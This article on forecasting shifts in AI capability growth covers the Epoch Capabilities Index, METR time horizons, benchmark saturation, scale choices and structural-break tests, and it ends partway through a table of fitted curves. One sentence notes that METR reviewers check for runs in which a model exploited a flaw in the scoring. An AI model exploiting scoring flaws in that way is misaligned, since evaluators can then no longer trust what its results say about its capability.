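# Forecasting shifts between rapid progress and plateaus in AI capability

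## What counts as a shift in the pace of AI progress

Most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) project that models will keep improving at the pace of the past few years, but sometimes the pace changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score rose by about 8 points a year between December 2021 and April 2024, and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025. The increase in pace roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

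Scores on this scale are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), so a gain of 15 points is three quarters of the gap between those two models. When the index was new, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. By that conversion, the time horizon doubled about every seven and a half months before April 2024 and about every four months afterwards.

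A forecaster who extrapolated from past scores on 1 March 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days, by far the longest lead that Epoch AI has found, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 points against GPT-4's 126.2 in Epoch AI's figures of September 2026, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A trend drawn through the previous twelve months would have been almost flat, and one drawn from late 2021 would have risen by about 8 points a year. The best score rose by 16 points in the next twelve months, so the trend based on more recent data would have been further off.

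The forecaster did not have these numbers, either. The scale depends on GPT-5, so it could not have existed in this form before August 2025, and Epoch AI recomputes old scores as it adds models and tests. In March 2024 there were only separate tests, each covering a limited range of difficulty. Forecasting was easier half a year later, though still not easy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) extended a straight line from the best scores as of the start of September 2024. Its predictions for the following year were slightly too low. The researchers chose that date as a hard case because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that month.

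### Terms

Capability here means how well a model does across a broad range of tasks, reduced to one number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since Anthropic's models tend to score higher than predicted on a coding test and lower on a test that involves images. A developer is an organisation that trains models, and a release occurs when it makes a model available to outsiders.

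The frontier is the highest capability of any model released up to a given date. To find it, Epoch AI went through 149 models in order of date and kept the 17 that beat every earlier one. The frontier can never fall, and it rises only when someone releases a more capable model. Release dates can trail the underlying advance by months. For example, Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024 and released in April 2025.

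A phase, which statisticians call a regime, is a period in which capability grows at a roughly constant pace. A plateau is a phase with little or no growth. A breakpoint is the estimated date when one phase changes to another. Epoch AI has pointed out that real accelerations could be gradual, in which case a single breakpoint is only an approximation.

A shift can be a change of slope or a jump after which the old pace resumes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both with reasoning models, a one-off rise in level and a trend two to three times as steep. In later Epoch AI figures, the line fitted to reasoning models stands at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, and the line for other models at about 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older pace. The reasoning-model line also rises 14 points a year, against 6 for other models, so the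 gap widens by 8 points every year. A forecaster who mistakes a jump for a new slope will therefore be further off each year.

The older pace is 6 points a year in this comparison and 8 in the one that opened the section because the two calculations cover different models. The lower figure is for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it leaves out the gains that led to GPT-4. The apparent size of a speed-up therefore depends partly on the starting point.

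### Why forecasters use a logarithmic scale

It also depends on the scale. Suppose the time horizon *h* doubles every *d* months, starting from *h*₀. After *t* months it is

*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Plotted against time, this is a curve that gets ever steeper, although nothing about the process has changed. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives

log₂ *h* = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*d*

which is a straight line with slope 1/*d*. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so constant doubling looks like constant growth, and the line bends only if the doubling time changes.

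The change in pace looks much larger in minutes than in doublings when progress is measured by the time horizons from the testing organisation METR. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5.4 minutes in March 2023, o1 had one of 39 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August 2025. In minutes gained per month, progress was eight times as fast between o1 and GPT-5 as between GPT-4 and o1, but steady exponential growth would produce most of that increase. In doublings, the pace rose by a factor of about 1.7, from one every seven months or so to roughly one every four, and only this smaller increase is evidence of a shift. The ECI needs no such conversion if 5 points correspond to one doubling, because the index then already behaves like a logarithm of the time horizon.

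### Four things people call a plateau

People who say AI progress has plateaued may be referring to a saturated benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%, and once the best models approach the maximum, the score stops rising even if capability keeps improving. Ho and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, on which o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly even though they are more than 4 ECI points apart. Saturation can obscure an acceleration just as easily. In the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that most of the benchmarks in its collection were too easy to measure the model's capability precisely, which left wide error bars on the score.

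In a period of slower growth, by contrast, capability does rise less quickly. If growth returned to 6 points a year after two years at 14, the time horizon would still double about every ten months, assuming the early relationship between points and time horizon holds. The slowdown would probably feel like a standstill, but a forecast of no growth would soon be badly wrong.

A plateau in the strict sense means no growth at all. It is hard to distinguish from a gap between releases, when the frontier stays flat because nobody has published a better model yet. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, which held the top position for a median of about seven weeks, so two flat months are unremarkable. After GPT-4's time at the top, the longest was o1's, at 98 days, and a gap much longer than that would be some evidence that progress had slowed. Release timing can also produce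 a false acceleration, because the frontier appears to grow faster if developers release smaller improvements more often. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive record-setters instead of holding the score flat until the next release, and its broad conclusions still held.

The year after GPT-4's release looks more like a long gap than a plateau, though this is easier to judge in hindsight. Frontier scores alone can't show which it was, but other developers' scores help. Mistral AI, a French company, went from 112 points in September 2023 to 121 in February 2024. Anthropic went from 119.5 with Claude 2 in July 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus. Progress had clearly not stopped across the field. However, these companies were mostly catching up with what OpenAI had already shown to be possible, which may be easier than advancing the frontier.

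### One series or a panel

The frontier is a single time series, with one number for each date. A panel tracks several units, in this case developers, over the same dates. The table shows the Epoch AI score of the best model that each of five developers had released by each of four dates.

| | 1 March 2024 | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2026 | 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 126.5 | 142.7 | 156.2 | 162.5 |
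| OpenAI | 126.2 | 142.7 | 156.2 | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 126.5 | 141.8 | 155.0 | 162.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 116.9 | 136.2 | 154.6 | 157.1 |
| Meta AI | 113.6 | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 |
| Mistral AI | 121.0 | 128.8 | 135.3 | 142.5 |

The top row is enough for many purposes, such as forecasting when a model of a given capability will exist, regardless of who builds it. But it does not show what happened to Meta, whose best score rose by 4 points in the year to March 2026 while the frontier rose by more than 13. Meta then gained 22 points in under six months. The other rows are needed to study why some developers stall, or whether a stalled developer is likely to recover.

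The panel also helps avoid mistaking a change of leader for a change of pace. If the leader has 126 points and gains 6 a year, while a rival has 118 and gains 14, the rival catches up after one year and takes the lead. The slope of the frontier then jumps from 6 to 14, a clear breakpoint, even though neither developer has changed its pace. Totals can mislead in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew.

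Panels have few data points because there are few developers, and each releases few models that improve on its earlier best. Many smaller developers' scores also have wide margins of error. The frontier has few data points too, but it combines the best models from all developers.

### Why do the same developers keep advancing?

Developers that advanced recently tend to advance again. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, and seven of those ten were followed by another OpenAI record. Success may itself raise the chance of further success (state dependence, in statistical terms), for instance because a leading model brings in revenue that pays for more computing power. Or OpenAI may have had lasting advantages that don't appear in tables of scores and would have kept it ahead however any particular model turned out. If success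 leads to more success, one lucky breakthrough or failed model can change a developer's prospects for years. If lasting advantages explain the pattern, the effect of a surprisingly good or bad result should fade, and forecasters should rely on a developer's long-run record and give its latest model little extra weight. Both times that Google DeepMind took the record in this period, OpenAI took the next one, which fits lasting advantages slightly better, but twelve successions are far too few to decide between the two explanations.

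### Recognising, dating and predicting a shift

"Forecasting a shift" can mean three tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is to recognise that a shift has already happened. Even this takes time, because one unusually good model looks the same at first as the start of a faster trend. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of the pace and could usually detect it within two to three months, but their method also detected a shift in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed.

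Dating the shift is harder, but the date matters because it limits what could have caused the shift. The best estimate for the 2024 acceleration is 8 April, five months before the first reasoning models came out. But Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, so the shift could have begun at almost any time during GPT-4's lead or in the months after it.

The hardest task is to estimate in advance the probability that the pace will change, such as the chance that the frontier will gain fewer than 5 points over the next year. Recognising and dating a past shift do not provide this probability. In 2026, for example, Anthropic analysed its own models by comparing the slope before and after three possible breakpoints. It found that progress had sped up at all three, but by a factor that ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the date chosen. Anthropic wrote that it did not know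 whether the trend would continue with later models.

From data accessed on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected a frontier of about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval allows for uncertainty in the scores and the fitted line, and for the scatter of individual models around that line, but not for a change in the pace of progress. A forecaster who thinks a plateau or another acceleration is quite possible has to estimate that chance separately and widen the interval accordingly.

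## How benchmark scores become a capability series

Forecasters can't observe capability directly, so they infer it from test results, such as an AI model answering 73% of the questions on a benchmark. They need a statistical model to combine many such results into a single measure of capability over time. Some of the statistical model's assumptions affect whether progress appears to speed up or slow down.

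### Putting different tests on one scale

Ho and colleagues give each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability around that point. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can answer one of them can probably answer most. The slope is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

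The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. A complete set would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. Models that took different sets of benchmarks can still be compared if those sets overlap. For example, if one group of models took benchmarks A and B and a later group took B and C, their scores on B show how far apart the two groups are. The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to link the benchmarks.

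The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores (least squares), with a mild penalty on extreme values. The procedure doesn't use release dates or assume any trend over time, but Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

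The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, and doubling them all while halving the slopes changes no prediction either. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI assigns them 130 and 150, so one of the original units equals about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

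The growth rate doesn't depend heavily on any particular benchmark. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date mattered more, as adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicise, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large.

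### Why steady progress can look like a plateau

Take a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 1, and let capability rise by exactly 0.5 a year from 0.

| Year | Capability | 4 × (capability − 1) | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −4 | 2% | |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4 | 98% | 10 |

Capability grew at the same pace throughout, but the scores alone suggest a slow start, a take-off in the second year and a plateau in the fourth. The third column corrects for this by applying the inverse of the sigmoid, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), to each score *p*. The resulting values, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, are evenly spaced.

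The remedy works poorly near the ends of the curve, where small errors in the score become large errors in the capability estimate. If a score of 50% could be off by one percentage point either way, the estimate has a range of 0.02 capability units, or two weeks of progress at this pace. At 98%, the same error gives a range of 0.28 units, or almost seven months. A saturated benchmark therefore provides very little information about whether progress has continued, and a forecaster needs a harder test that the same models have also taken.

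Real scores follow the same pattern. Epoch AI has published scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, alongside ECI values from an earlier version of the index. GPT-4 solved 1% of the problems at 125.7 ECI points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% at 130. The score was 31% for o1-preview at 134.7, 73% for o1 at 140.8 and 87% for GPT-5 at 150. It rose by about 1.4 percentage points per ECI point at the bottom of this range, almost 7 in the middle and 1.5 at the top. From o3 to GPT-5, both at their high reasoning settings, the score rose from 84% to 91% on this test but from 10% to 27% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test.

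Most models score close to zero on new benchmarks, which makes the difficulty of these benchmarks hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates it.

### Measuring capability in human working time

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), uses a unit that has meaning outside the tests. To set a length for each task, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's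 estimate.

METR then runs the AI model on every task, usually six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. Finally, it fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

*p* = σ(*a* − *b* × log₂ *t*)

This is almost the same formula that Ho and colleagues use, but with the logarithm of human time instead of an estimated difficulty. The 50% time horizon *h* is the task length at which the expression in brackets is zero, so log₂ *h* = *a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The model would then succeed on 73% of 64-minute tasks and 27% of 256-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be 49 minutes.

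A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

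Errors in the human times carry over to the horizons, but they often don't change the trend. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would double without changing the doubling time. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several such errors. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would understate the length of long tasks in particular and so distort the doubling time too.

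### How new tasks changed the trend

In January 2026, METR replaced its original set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53, and moved the tests to different software. The table shows how these changes affected the estimates.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
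| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The AI models were the same, but older ones now had shorter horizons and newer ones had longer horizons, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the horizon's yearly growth from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold. The estimated growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 rose from 26-fold to 61-fold. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the new software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

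The new version's doubling time since 2023 falls within the old version's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable. METR's intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two versions share most of their tasks, so their results should have been closer.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the stretch by regressing the logarithm of the new horizon on the logarithm of the old one for seven AI systems with both. The slope would be 1 if the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, but it was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing 165 days by 1.206 gives 137, so this stretch alone accounts for most of the apparent speed-up. A forecaster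 who joined old figures for early models to new figures for later ones could easily mistake the revision for an acceleration. The size of the stretch is very uncertain with only seven systems, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a departure of 10%.

Analysis choices also matter more as models approach the limits of the tasks. In a March 2026 METR note, one of its researchers described a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. When models succeed at nearly every task, few failures remain to show where the curve crosses 50%. So if the tasks become too easy, the result may be very wide error bars instead of a flat line. In version 1.0, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and the additional long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times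 for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, states that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between version 1.1's doubling times for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Because the tasks have changed again, comparing these doubling times is weak evidence of whether the pace has changed.

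The horizon also covers a narrow kind of work. METR describes its version 1.1 tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. In a January 2026 note, METR pointed out that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, and that it had no tasks in which a model goes back and forth with a person. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A straight line through the horizons is therefore evidence about work that can be checked automatically, and progress elsewhere may be slower.

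### How much evidence lies behind the series

Costa set out to forecast capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and concluded that public data could not support such a forecast. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both.

Open and closed systems tend to lack different data. All 35 open systems, meaning those whose developers had published the trained model, had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 lacked a compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems had both, which is enough to fit a line but hardly enough to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

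The record also depends heavily on METR. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from version 1.1 of METR's time horizon. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. Costa chose the systems for a particular purpose, so the percentages would differ in another sample. The ECI, for instance, draws on many more tests. But adding more of METR's horizon results cannot reveal a quirk that all of METR's tasks share.

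### Whether acceleration depends on the choice of scale

Capability has no natural unit, so the choice to count each doubling as one unit of progress, as a logarithmic axis does, is open to question. Tests can rank models, but stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would not change the ranking.

Stretching a capability scale can create or remove an acceleration, even when it preserves the order of the scores. Suppose capability *C* rises at a constant rate *r*, and *g* is any order-preserving conversion to a new scale. The pace on the new scale is *g*′(*C*) × *r*, where *g*′ is the slope of *g*. Steady progress therefore becomes an acceleration if *g* gets steeper as capability rises, and a slowdown if *g* flattens. For example, values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years rise steadily, but their squares (1, 4, 9, 16) speed up and their square roots (1, 1.41, 1.73, 2) slow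 down.

Under the sigmoid used in the model behind the ECI, a rise from 12% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 98%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, under which equal gains in percentage points count as equal gains in capability within that range. It fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the sigmoid. Once the researchers choose one shape for every benchmark, the overlapping tests determine the distances between models, but they would determine only the order of the models if each benchmark could have its own shape.

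Costa gives an example in which the choice of scale changes how gains on one test relate to gains on another. Six AI systems had scores on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With the inverse sigmoid applied to both sets of scores, the slope was 0.98, meaning that a gain on MMLU went with a nearly equal gain on MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms of the percentages.

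Human working time has a real unit, the hour, but Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of it do not correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

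Their analysis also provides the best reply to the objection. Besides horizons, they estimated each AI model's ability from its odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One step up in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, whatever its length. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's trend can therefore be read as a trend in the odds of success, without assuming that every doubling of task length is an equal gain. Forecasters have a good reason to use that scale if they want to know how often AI will succeed at tasks like METR's. But the reply applies only to such tasks and doesn't provide a unit for capability in general.

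The evidence for an acceleration would be stronger if independent measures showed it at the same time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and both series suggest a faster pace from 2024. But more than half of the benchmarks they list came out in or after April 2024, which is also the best estimate for the breakpoint. Many of the newer tests involve mathematics, coding or long tasks, in which reasoning models do especially well. If METR's longer tasks favour the same skills, both series could show an acceleration partly because of what they test. This possibility makes their agreement weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the acceleration was an artefact.

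Several useful claims hold on any scale that keeps the models in order:

- A complete standstill remains a standstill. A period of slower growth may not, because a different scale can make the same period look steady.
- The order of the models stays the same, and so do the dates of new records and the length of each lead.
- Lags measured in time also survive. In August 2026, Mistral AI's best score was 142.5, just below the 142.7 that OpenAI had reached by March 2025. If those scores put the models in the right order, Mistral was at least 17 months behind.
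- If one developer took a year to get from one level to another and a second developer took six months, the second was faster on every scale.

Claims that compare different parts of the scale depend on which scale is chosen. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whereas many people found the first jump more impressive. Deciding which jump was larger requires agreeing on a scale, and so does deciding whether progress has doubled in speed.

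The choice of axis also affects forecasts. It changes the predicted date on which a model will first reach a 100-hour horizon, though not the actual date. If the horizon went from 10 hours to 20 in the past year, a straight line in hours reaches 100 after another eight years, while a straight line in doublings reaches it in about two years and four months. Past data can show which kind of line has predicted better, but not which scale is the true one.

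### Which models enter the series

Frontier trends usually include only models that set a record when released. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering the trend line, but it also selects for scores that are high by chance. Suppose ten models are equally capable and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest of twenty would be about 1.9 points too high. A year with more releases will therefore show a slightly higher frontier even if the models are no better. The effect is small compared with a year's growth of 15 ECI points, but it could matter over a few months.

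The analyst must also decide what counts as one model. In Epoch AI's earlier data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. When the index was new, that 4.4-point gap corresponded to almost a doubling of the time horizon. If a series used the basic setting for early models and the best setting for later ones, part of its growth would come from the change in settings.

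Missing measurements can create an apparent plateau. METR doesn't test every release, and an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. After its May 2026 update, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A frontier drawn from METR's data stays flat until METR publishes a higher figure, even if a better model is already available.

The last choice is whether the series has one point per record-setting release or one value per day, with the score held constant until the next record. Daily values suit software that expects evenly spaced data, but they add no information about capability. The 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026 would become about 1,200 daily values, and GPT-4, which led for 352 days, would supply roughly 30% of the data instead of one point in 17. A regression that treated the daily values as independent would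 report a margin of error roughly eight times too small, so ordinary gaps between releases could look like significant changes of pace.

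## Detecting a change of pace in the data

Capability data never follow a straight line exactly, so a forecaster has to judge whether a bend is a real change of pace or scatter. The usual approach is to fit a line with one bend and check whether it fits the data better than a straight line by more than chance would explain. The forecaster also needs to know how often the same procedure finds a bend when the pace hasn't changed.

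### Fitting a line with a bend

The simplest model of a single change of pace is

*y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

where *y* is the frontier score at time *t*, and *τ* is the date of the break. Before *τ* the last term is zero and the slope is *b*. Afterwards the slope is *b* + *c*, and the two parts meet at *τ* without a jump. If the analyst knows *τ*, least squares gives the other three numbers. Otherwise the analyst tries many dates, fits the line for each one, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

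Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the change, leaving out the first and last tenth of the range, where very few models would determine one of the slopes. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because *c* can be zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty for every parameter:

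BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *k* × ln(*n*)

Here RSS is the sum of squared errors, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four, counting the date of the bend, so with 17 data points the extra parameters add 2 × ln(17), or 5.7, to BIC. In Epoch AI's data the bend reduced the squared errors by about 40%, which lowered the first term by about 9. BIC therefore fell by 3.4, from 50.4 to 47.0.

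Epoch AI converts that gain into a Bayes factor of nearly 6, so the data are almost six times as probable under the bent line as under the straight one. A forecaster who initially thought the straight line three times as likely as the bent one would now favour the bent line by about two to one.

Epoch AI also created 2,000 datasets by drawing at random from the 17 points, with repeats allowed, and the bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of them. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models. The resampling doesn't show how often a straight trend would be mistaken for a bent one, because the resampled data keep any bend in the original data.

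### Why searching for the date makes tests too lenient

An analyst who has a reason to test one particular date, such as the release of o1-preview, can use the standard test, which compares the fit with and without a bend at that date. If nothing has changed, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An analyst who tries many dates and reports the best one is more likely to exceed 3.84 by chance. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates are far from independent because they split the data in almost the same way, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

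Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest statistic across all the dates behaves when there is no break. If one coefficient can change and the search leaves out 15% of the data at each end, the 5% threshold is 8.68 in Andrews's corrected 2003 tables. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the approach to several breaks. Their procedure tests for one break, splits the data there, and then tests each part for another. With the same settings, the threshold is 8.58 for the first break and rises to 10.13 for the second because there are then two segments to search.

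Neither set of thresholds quite suits a capability series. Both assume a long series and explanatory variables without a trend, but here the explanatory variable is time. When a line bends without jumping, moving the bend by a month barely changes the fit, so searching across dates amounts to fewer separate attempts and the threshold should be lower. For evenly spaced, independent data and a search like Epoch AI's, a standard approximation gives a threshold of roughly 7.

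The comparable statistic for Epoch AI's 17 models is about 9, which is above the threshold of 7, so there is still evidence for an acceleration after the correction. BIC's penalty of 5.7 is below the threshold, so using BIC alone would detect bends slightly too often. The threshold of 7 is probably also too low for so few points.

### How often a search raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on their own capability scale and also found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year (about 8 to 16 ECI points a year). They counted a change as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled, so this one narrowly missed their threshold. The rule doesn't account for how precisely the slopes are known. A 1.95-fold increase that lasts for two years is better evidence of an acceleration than a 2.5-fold increase over three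 months.

To test the method, the researchers created artificial histories in which they knew the true pace of progress. In a typical example, 600 models appear over ten years, and capability grows steadily until the start of 2027, when the pace doubles. They test each model on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks and discard scores close to 0 or 100%. They then estimate capabilities from the remaining scores, as they would with real data, and look for a change of pace.

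With moderate noise, the method could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster if every model sped up than if only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method detected a fourfold increase in pace only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

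The method raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed, on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. An alarm is therefore fairly weak evidence. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method detects 90% of real doublings, then 100 such situations would produce 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would raise the probability to only 37%. It would rise to 62% if the false-alarm rate were 14%, and to 29% if the rate were 54%.

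A recent change of pace is hard to detect partly because little data follows it. If results arrive at a steady rate, the error in a slope shrinks with the length of the period to the power of 1.5, so a slope from three months of data has eight times the error of one from a full year. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview shows the effect. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the split at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview.

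Ho and colleagues call their own method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

### Which curve predicts later scores best?

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores that they had not been fitted to. It used four metrics:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
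- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of mathematics problems
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no external tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric.

| Curve | Formula | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
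| Piecewise line | Straight, or with one break if that lowers BIC | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
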